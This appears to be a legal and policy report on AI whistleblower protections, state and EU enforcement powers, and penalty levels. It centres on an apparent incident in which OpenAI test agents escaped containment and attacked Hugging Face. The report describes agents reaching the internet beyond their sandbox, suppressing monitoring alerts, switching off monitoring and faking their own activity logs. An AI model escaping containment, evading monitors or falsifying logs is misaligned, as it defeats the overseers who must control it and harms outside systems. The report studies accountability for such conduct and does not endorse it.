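SB 53 protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This should include someone who tests whether models can help with biological weapons. It may not include an engineer who trains models and happens to notice a danger, and the definition does not mention contractors or former staff. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, so it would protect the engineer for reporting that the company had broken SB 53, but might not for reporting a danger that broke no law.

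The employee may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The California Legislature left the state's Office of Emergency Services off this list, even though companies send their incident reports there. It also left off journalists and outside safety organisations.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers. She does not have to be right. If a large developer skips a test it promised in its safety framework, a covered employee can report that without showing that anyone was in danger. Sayidali and colleagues overlook such reports when they criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures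 only when the risk is catastrophic. Their criticism is fair when the framework is vague, because there is then less for the company to violate. An employee who finds that a chatbot is harming vulnerable users one at a time may not be protected on either ground.

A large frontier developer must also let covered employees report these concerns anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

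An anonymous channel to the directors could help a warning get past a manager who doesn't want to hear it, but it may be slow. If an OpenAI employee had used such a channel in late May, the directors might not have seen the report until August, after the attack on Hugging Face. Anonymity also protects an employee less when only a few people knew about the problem.

### Proving retaliation

A company rarely admits that it dismissed someone for raising concerns. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to tell who is right.

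SB 53 makes such cases easier for the employee. She first has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal, but she doesn't have to show that it was the main reason. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a more demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose an employee tells the Attorney General about a skipped test, and a month later the company dismisses her for copying files. A message in which her manager complains about the report might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the company. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone, such as records showing that it had dismissed others for the same thing.

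A court can also act before the case ends, for instance by ordering the company to keep the employee on. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rules, and the court must consider whether leaving the dismissal in place would make her colleagues afraid to speak up. The company cannot suspend the order just by appealing. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

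### Illinois, New York and Europe

Illinois's whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027. They require an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already requires all three, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents them as improvements on California's approach. Covered employees in Illinois can also use the state Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline, much as Californians can use their Attorney General's hotline.

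New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so it doesn't require companies to set up an internal reporting channel. But the state's general labour law partly fills this gap by protecting people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. An engineer in New York who is not on a safety team may therefore have better protection than one in California.

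In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act by model providers. Protection from dismissal comes from a separate law, the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. If employees show that they made a protected report and were then dismissed or otherwise harmed, the employer must prove that it had proper grounds for its action.

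The directive mostly protects reports of breaches, but this leaves fewer reports of danger unprotected than it would in America. Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks, so a serious danger that a company ignores is probably a breach already. The larger problem is protecting employees outside Europe. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European employment law may not protect her job, and California's list of permitted recipients does not include foreign regulators.

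| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | State Attorney General; federal authorities; managers and some colleagues |
| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Illegal acts; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors; public bodies |
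| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, former employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | The company; authorities; the public in limited cases |
| Proposed federal act | Employees, former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; substantial and specific dangers to public safety, health or national security | Managers; US Attorney General; regulators and police; Congress |

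### The proposed federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The protections will become law by this route only if Congress includes them in the final text.

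Under Grassley's bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and receive twice the pay she had lost. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, set out its weaknesses in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The most serious may be the wording of the clause on dangers, which covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to one. An employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any response as a defence. Another weakness is that the bill protects reports of lawbreaking only when the law is federal. A researcher who reported a violation of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections unless she could also show a danger.

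Other gaps come from the way AI companies employ people. The median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, roughly half of it in shares or similar awards. Courts have not settled whether an employee can recover shares that she had not yet fully earned when she lost her job. Many researchers are also in the country on visas that depend on their employer, so losing their job could force them to leave. Gitau and colleagues propose adding shares to the bill's definition of back pay and letting people stay for up to two years, renewable while their complaints are pending.

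They also want to ban agreements that could discourage a protected report. The bill stops a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but an employee who doesn't know that may never speak up. American securities regulators already have a rule against impeding reports, and can act on an intimidating contract without showing that it silenced anyone. SB 53 partly does the same by banning contracts that prevent protected reports. But it still lets a company forbid staff to talk to journalists, so it would not have outlawed every part of OpenAI's old exit agreements.

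### The dismissals at OpenAI

News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Early reports said they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

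The researchers disputed this in an open letter a week later and gave their own accounts on social media, which NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes:

- Balesni, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
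- Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack. He said OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

According to the letter, Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also denied leaking information to the press about new models that would be harder to monitor. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

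OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond contact with an outside evaluator, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company did not answer questions about which policies the three researchers had broken. All three had publicly called for slower development or raised safety concerns in September, which makes the timing look bad but doesn't show why OpenAI acted. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right without seeing the evidence from the investigation.

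SB 53 probably would not protect the disclosures even if the researchers' account is accurate. Balesni and Korbak have a good argument that they were covered employees, because they worked on the investigation of a serious incident. But METR is not the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague, and the researchers have not said publicly that they were reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The federal bill would not protect them either. The EU directive probably would not help, because METR, as an evaluator, is neither an authority nor the general public.

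The researchers would have a better case if they had also warned their managers about a danger or violation that SB 53 covers, and that warning had contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. A record of clear policy violations would help it prove this, but unexplained accusations in a phone call would not.

### Should the law protect more disclosures?

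Companies have good reasons to keep model designs and security flaws secret. An employee may disclose details without realising they are dangerous, and the company cannot make them secret again. If the law protected disclosures to any group that called itself a safety organisation, a spy could set up such a group to collect these secrets.

But government officials may not understand a technical warning, and an employee may want an expert's opinion before deciding whether she has anything to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helped write the analysis of the federal bill, runs a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Some questions, however, make little sense without that information.

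A narrower rule would protect employees who share information with an evaluator about the evaluator's assigned work, if the company had already given the evaluator access under a written agreement. The evaluator would already have a duty to keep secrets. Companies might respond by inviting fewer evaluators or giving them narrower tasks, so the rule would work best where the law requires an outside check. Illinois could start with the auditors that large developers must hire from 2028.

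Staff at outside evaluators need protection too. If a METR researcher discovered that a company had hidden bad test results, SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably not cover her, because she does not work for the company. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron's collapse, supports defining protected workers broadly. Two of the senators who wrote its whistleblower clause later complained that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

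Going public is harder to justify because people who might misuse the information can also read it. The EU directive protects employees who go public in certain cases, including when the authorities fail to act in time, generally within three months, or when the employee reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the United States, but would exclude classified information. The protection should probably also exclude details that would help someone carry out an attack, since a company's worst security flaws are often not classified. An employee could still tell the public that the Attorney General had ignored a warning about stolen model weights without explaining how to steal them.

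## Who enforces the duties, and with what powers?

An employee who reports a danger needs an authority that can act on the report. In California, that is mainly the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53 as well as the state's consumer, environmental and civil rights laws. New York will have a specialist office from January 2027. The European Union already has the AI Office, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that deceive their customers.

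These enforcers differ most in how much they can do without first persuading a judge.

| Enforcer | How it learns what a company is doing | What it can do on its own | What it needs a court for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State attorneys general | Subpoenas, complaints, whistleblowers, published documents | Investigate; negotiate a settlement | Enforcing a subpoena; penalties; orders to change |
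| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Registration statements; incident reports | Write rules; bill developers for its running costs | Penalties for most violations, which the state's Attorney General seeks |
| FTC | Demands for documents; compulsory written reports | Order a company to stop a deceptive practice, after a hearing before an in-house judge | Most penalties |
| AI Office, with the European Commission | Information requests; its own tests of a model | Order safeguards or withdrawal from the market; fine a company | Nothing, though the company can appeal |

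New York put its office inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office's most important power is to write rules. In 2017 the department used its existing powers to require financial companies to run cybersecurity programmes and report serious breaches within 72 hours, and it later fined some that did not comply. The new office could similarly use a rule to settle a question the legislature left open, such as what counts as deceiving a developer.

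The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and a broken safety promise could count as deception. It can also order companies to describe their business in writing, even when it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots people use as companions, including OpenAI. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an order the FTC has already obtained against it.

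### The AI Office's first months

Suppose the AI Office suspected that a company had skimped on its tests for cyberattacks. It would first ask for documents, and the company would risk a fine if it refused or gave a misleading answer. If the documents did not settle the matter, the office could test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it, and could demand access to the source code. If the tests raised a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could order the company to reduce the risk. It could also restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. Before ordering anything, the Commission could negotiate with the company and make the resulting promises binding.

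None of the three American state laws lets an official test a model.

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, and the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Judging by the requests, the office now expects each provider to have worked out whether its model poses systemic risk, drafted the necessary documents, appointed a European representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

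Questions like these will expose a company that has done nothing, but are less likely to expose one with tidy documents and poor tests, because the office would have to examine the model to discover that the tests were poor. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support such work and opened a channel for complaints from businesses that build on other companies' models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff in total, but that figure includes people who work on research funding and industrial policy. Caputo's expectation that the office would have too few people to examine every model still looks reasonable.

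The power to withdraw a model from the market also applies only in Europe. Losing European customers would hurt any large developer, but it would not stop the company from using or testing the model in San Francisco, where OpenAI was working when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### California investigates OpenAI

Bonta had opened a formal investigation into that attack by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Shopifreaks' summary of a Politico report. At the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI, as the California Attorney General's Office (2026) announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*.

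The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI then "thwarted" the investigation. He claims the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

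A company might withhold documents for legitimate reasons, such as legal privilege or the security of systems it is still repairing, or simply to stall. Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas, but a lawsuit lets him gather facts more broadly because each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

He sued OpenAI's business and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the Hugging Face attack, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

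### What the state has to prove

The complaint cites two old and very general laws. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance law, which governments have traditionally used against things like polluted water and blocked roads.

A practice is *fraudulent* under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public. The state must show that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were misleading, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it ran risky tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it was ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

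Much will depend on the exact wording of OpenAI's statements. If OpenAI wrote that it takes safety seriously, a court will probably treat that as a boast too general to prove false. A statement that staff monitor every test would be a factual claim, and OpenAI has admitted that it was not running its system for monitoring models' reasoning on the tests in question.

The state can also win by showing that a practice was *unfair*. Courts have defined unfairness in several ways, including by weighing the harm a practice causes against the company's reasons for it. OpenAI had a good reason to test how well its models could hack, since it needs to know this to protect people from them. It will find it harder to justify resuming the tests in July, after its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May.

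An *unlawful* practice is one that breaks some other law. The obvious laws to consider here are those against hacking. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, it would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. The state may therefore have a stronger case if it argues that the practice was fraudulent or unfair.

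Public nuisance is the more ambitious claim. The state must show that OpenAI created a condition that substantially and unreasonably interferes with the health, property or comfort of a considerable number of people. In 2017 a California appeals court applied this law to three companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 a California judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers, because the local governments suing them had not shown that misleading marketing had led to medically inappropriate prescriptions.

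It is simpler to show who caused the harm in OpenAI's case than in the paint or opioid cases. A paint or opioid company could point to builders, shops, doctors and patients who came between it and the victim, but nobody came between OpenAI and Hugging Face. The state will have more trouble showing that the nuisance was *public*, because the attack had one main victim and OpenAI said it did not affect customers' data.

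This may be why the allegation about other incidents matters. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state can prove a pattern, it can argue that the company's way of testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. Bot Mutiny notes that the Guardian's report of the suit does not explain what the incidents were. An agent that tried a blocked connection and failed would not endanger the public much, so the count is weak evidence until the state shows what happened in each case.

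Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

According to Boone, Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI laboratories had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions. The claim about other laboratories is true, and it may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was reasonable by industry standards. It does not answer the charge of misleading the public, because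 a company can describe a problem falsely even if its competitors have the same problem.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the risky conduct. Those profits may be hard to calculate, since nobody was paying for models that were still in testing. The order to change practices would probably matter more than the money. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to monitor every test of a model's hacking ability and report escapes to the state. California would then have the rules on testing that SB 53 left out, but only for OpenAI.

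### Why the case does not start from SB 53

In its biggest case against a frontier developer, California has put older law ahead of SB 53, its law on frontier developers. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and neither that page nor the opening pages mention SB 53. A breach of SB 53 would have to be alleged as an example of an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

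Claiming that OpenAI should have reported the attack would have been awkward, because another part of the state government had already said the opposite. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow spoke before OpenAI and METR published evidence of deception, such as agents faking parts of their own activity logs. A court could therefore disagree with him, although OpenAI's lawyers would certainly cite his statement.

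Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. Doing so would violate SB 53 only if those policies were part of OpenAI's official framework. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on any public statement the company made. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers fewer subjects and excuses reasonable mistakes, so the older law is easier to use.

Unlike SB 53, general law has no threshold of 10^26 operations and no minimum number of deaths, and judges can apply it to conduct that no legislator foresaw. SB 53 is still useful because general law does not tell a company in advance what to do. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could not have looked up in May what the Unfair Competition Law required when an agent reached the internet. General law also does not give officials a regular supply of information, so Bonta's lawyers have had to start almost from nothing.

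SB 53 was supposed to provide that information, but there is little sign that it has. At the August hearing, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying." Even so, the frameworks and transparency reports that SB 53 requires companies to publish are public promises. In a suit under the older law, prosecutors could compare the specific statements in them with what a company did.

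### The promises OpenAI made in order to restructure

California also has a power over OpenAI that it does not have over any other leading developer. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have special powers to regulate nonprofits, as the Associated Press' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025) explains. A charity must use its assets for its mission, so when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a company that could raise money more freely, the two attorneys general could have gone to court to stop it.

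They bargained instead. After investigating for a year and a half, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in October 2025 that he had won concessions from OpenAI on its use of charitable assets, on prioritizing safety and on staying in California (California Attorney General's Office, 2025, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*). Shopifreaks reports that the agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

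Under terms that Delaware's Attorney General, Kathleen Jennings, announced the same day, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the interests of shareholders, when they decide a question of safety or security. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

No American statute goes that far. SB 53 does not require directors to put safety ahead of profit, or companies to give anyone the power to stop a launch. The agreement also sets no minimum level of harm. An investigator could ask whether the committee heard about the escaped agents in May, what it did, and whether the directors weighed the cost of delay when they were supposed to consider only the mission. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the state could sue for breach of the agreement or use its powers over charities.

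But most of the duties concern who decides and what they may consider, and directors can usually describe their reasons in acceptable terms. A committee that meets, reads a report and approves a reckless test may have done everything the agreement requires. Members of the public cannot enforce the agreement if Bonta chooses not to. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has urged him to reopen it, and Teri Olle, director of the advocacy group Economic Security California, a coalition member, said he needed to "step in and revisit his agreement" to protect the public interest (EyesOnOpenAI).

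Bonta is also in an uncomfortable position because he approved the restructuring, and a finding that its safeguards failed would reflect badly on him. And he bargained for OpenAI to stay in California, which gives the state an interest in the company's success as well as its good behaviour.

### The other cases

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint of 1 June 2026 also names Sam Altman personally and combines consumer law and public nuisance claims with negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026). The complaint concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, including self-harm and violence. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of users' safety.

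Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their lawsuits were separate but coordinated, with shared lawyers and long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Many of the claims resemble those that states brought against Meta over teenagers' use of social media and that Meta settled in August. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

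These suits cover the harm chatbots do to people one at a time, which the frontier laws leave out. They also let small states take on a large company, because a state that could never staff such a case alone can share the work with seven others.

Another coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, demanding more openness and arguing that the company might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Mission Local reported that members of Congress have also demanded records, with little success.

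Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, citing several incidents in which models had entered or tried to enter outside systems (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

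Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association meet this test by counting the staff time it had spent responding to an insurer's policy, so the nonprofits may be able to do the same. Even then, few judges would want to halt five companies' research under a general law about business practices. But the nonprofits' suit avoids one weakness of Bonta's by treating escaped agents as an industry-wide problem.

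### What enforcers can't see

These cases all depend heavily on what companies have chosen to disclose. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI. Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack came from OpenAI and from a report by METR and Redwood Research, and OpenAI set the limits of their investigation. It covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. A prosecutor would want to know how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed and how well it had responded, but Mission Local reported that the researchers had agreed not to examine those questions.

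Relying on self-reports can also lead enforcers to pursue the wrong companies. In July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment, and KQED pointed out that other developers' silence did not prove they had had no incidents. Meta disclosed a case of its own within weeks. A company that monitors its agents badly will have fewer incidents to admit, so a prosecutor who relies on admissions may sue a more careful rival. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is therefore partly justified. It would be best for the state to ask every large developer the same questions, as the AI Office has started to do.

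Attorneys general also face a lack of expertise. In its announcement, the Pennsylvania office said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, when the model had actually broken out of a test. The difference matters legally because many consumer laws are easier to apply to a product on sale than to an internal experiment. Bonta has said his office is "beefing up" its knowledge of AI through a new programme, according to The Criterion AI. California's legislature has considered a bill to require such a programme. An attorney general can also hire outside experts for a single case, but they come in after the event and may leave when the case ends.

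Officials also choose which companies to pursue, and politics can affect the choice. Voters elect the attorney general in most states, including California, and a suit against a famous company attracts attention. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reported that Bonta said in September he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he has sued only OpenAI. The reason may be that the evidence against OpenAI is stronger, since its staff had several warnings before the attack. But nobody outside his office can check that, because prosecutors rarely explain why they decided not to sue.

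Political influence over enforcement is more direct at the federal level. In March 2025 President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. That July the White House told the agency to review earlier actions that might burden AI development, and in December the FTC cancelled a year-old order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The order was open to reasonable objections, because the FTC had not shown that anyone had used the tool to deceive customers. But an AI company can reasonably expect the agency's interest in it to depend on who is president. There are many state attorneys general, from both parties, so a company is less likely to escape all of them, though it may face several cases about the same conduct.

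### A regulator or a prosecutor?

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out when a society should regulate safety in advance and when it should rely on lawsuits afterwards. Lawsuits have the advantage when companies understand the risks better than officials do. They can also be cheaper, since the state acts only if something goes wrong. Regulation has the advantage when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause or might escape being sued.

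Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than any government does, which favours leaving the precautions to them. But no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, and a legal case brought afterwards would come too late to prevent the deaths. Victims may also fail to discover whose model hurt them. Hugging Face, for example, detected an intruder but did not know which model was responsible until OpenAI made the connection.

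Prosecution has worked fairly well so far for moderate harm. Bonta filed his case about four months after the attack, and he needed no new law or agency. A trial could take years, but the threat of one may lead OpenAI to settle and accept outside monitoring sooner. A prosecutor also doesn't have to stay on good terms with a company to keep doing the job, whereas a regulator who meets the same few firms every month may come to share their views.

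A prosecutor can do much less while a danger is growing and nobody has been hurt yet. In June 2026 no Californian official had a legal right to be told that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet. Even if an employee had tipped off the Attorney General, his office would have had to build a case for a judge while the tests continued. If the company had been required to inform a specialist regulator, the regulator could have telephoned that day and asked why the agents were still running. This assumes that the regulator would have understood the warning, which OpenAI's own leaders did not. It would therefore need staff who had worked on such systems. It would also need enough authority that a company would take the call seriously.

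New York could combine the two approaches, because its office can write rules and its Attorney General can sue. The office will have no record of its own in January 2027, and at first it will know only what companies file. It could learn much from the documents and testimony in California's case, if the case produces them and the court does not seal them. They might show which warnings OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, and New York could then require every large developer to report similar warnings.

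## Do fines and damages cost enough to change a company's conduct?

New York's office could require developers to report early warnings, but a company might prefer to keep quiet and risk a fine. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker described how someone who cares only about money would make such a choice. Breaking a rule brings a gain, G, and a chance, p, of paying a penalty, F. The penalty deters that person only if p × F is larger than G.

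Suppose a company has promised in its safety framework to have outsiders test every new model. The test would delay a launch by a week, which would cost the company $100 million in profit. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of paying a penalty for skipping the test, the penalty must be more than $200 million to deter it. A California court can impose at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. Even if the company were certain to pay that, it would still make $99 million more by skipping the test.

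One in two is also a generous estimate. Somebody has to notice that the company skipped the test, the Attorney General has to sue, and a judge has to rule against the company. If each of these has even odds, p is one in eight and the penalty must exceed $800 million.

### How large the penalties are

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after a first violation, as the Illinois act does. New York had originally set the maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

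The table compares these limits with the $200 million in the example. It includes two general consumer laws that states have used against OpenAI.

| Law | Maximum for one violation | Violations needed to exceed $200 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | 201 |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million | 68 |
| New York's original text | $10 million, then $30 million | 8 |
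| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 | 80,001 |
| Florida's consumer protection law | $10,000, if wilful | 20,001 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1, if turnover is above about $6.7 billion |

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes and $3 million every 23. But Becker's condition depends on what a company gains from a breach, which may have little to do with its revenue. If filing an incident report took $50,000 worth of staff time, a $1 million penalty would deter any company that saw more than a 5% chance of paying it. The state limits are probably high enough to get routine paperwork done, but they are far too low when obeying the law would delay a launch or an honest report would invite a lawsuit.

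The European limit on fines grows with the company, but with a delay, because it is based on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If every quarter of 2025 had been the same, the Commission could have fined the company at most about $170 million in 2026, which would not have been enough in the example. The limit for 2027 should be above $1 billion, since two quarters of revenue at the latest level would total $34 billion. The Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, and the fine must be proportionate, so it may be well below the limit.

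### What counts as one violation?

The California Legislature capped SB 53's penalties at $1 million per violation without saying how to count violations. Suppose a company skips its promised outside test for three models while falsely claiming on its website for 100 days that it tests every model. A judge might treat this as one bad policy, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or count three untested models and one false statement, with a maximum of $4 million. If each day of the false statement counted separately, the maximum would be $103 million. In New York, a company could also argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if a court had already penalised it for an earlier one.

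The number of violations a court counts can matter more than the limit on the penalty for each one. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The consumer laws allowed no more than $2,500 per violation, but the trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications. Florida's lawyers could try to count violations in a similar way. They allege that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT and that OpenAI collects their personal data without their parents' consent. At $10,000 a child, the maximum penalty for 20,000 children would be $200 million.

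Fining a company for each violation works best when the company misleads many customers. A reckless laboratory test may mislead nobody, so it could count as a single violation even if it is dangerous.

Legislators could set a penalty that grows each day. Illinois and New York already do this for disclosure statements, but at $1,000 a day, the penalty for a full year is only $365,000. The company in the example gains about $14 million for each day it launches early, so if it had a 50% chance of having to pay, the daily penalty would have to exceed $29 million to deter it. Legislators could also tie the penalty to the gain. Federal criminal law lets courts fine an offender twice what it made from the crime, but that deters an offender only if it thinks its chance of having to pay is above 50%.

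A penalty that is too small might even encourage the conduct it punishes. In a 2000 study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, six of ten Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups at those centres roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the fine was dropped. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A developer might similarly come to treat a $1 million penalty as the price of breaking a promise. But a company has more reason to hesitate than a parent does, because a victim could later use a deliberate breach as evidence of recklessness.

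Legal penalties would matter less if damage to a company's reputation cost it enough to change its conduct. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues used share prices to estimate that cost. When American companies misreported their finances, the damage to their reputations cost shareholders several times as much as all the legal penalties. But when companies broke environmental laws, their share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties alone would explain. Investors and customers punish a company that cheats them but seem to care much less about harm to strangers. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers, so legal penalties are probably more necessary for AI developers than for companies that deceive their own customers.

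### Court orders and lost contracts

A court order can cost a company much more than a fine. In the example, an order delaying the launch by four weeks would cost $400 million. If the company thought there was a 50% chance of such an order, its expected loss would be $200 million, twice what it gained by skipping the test.

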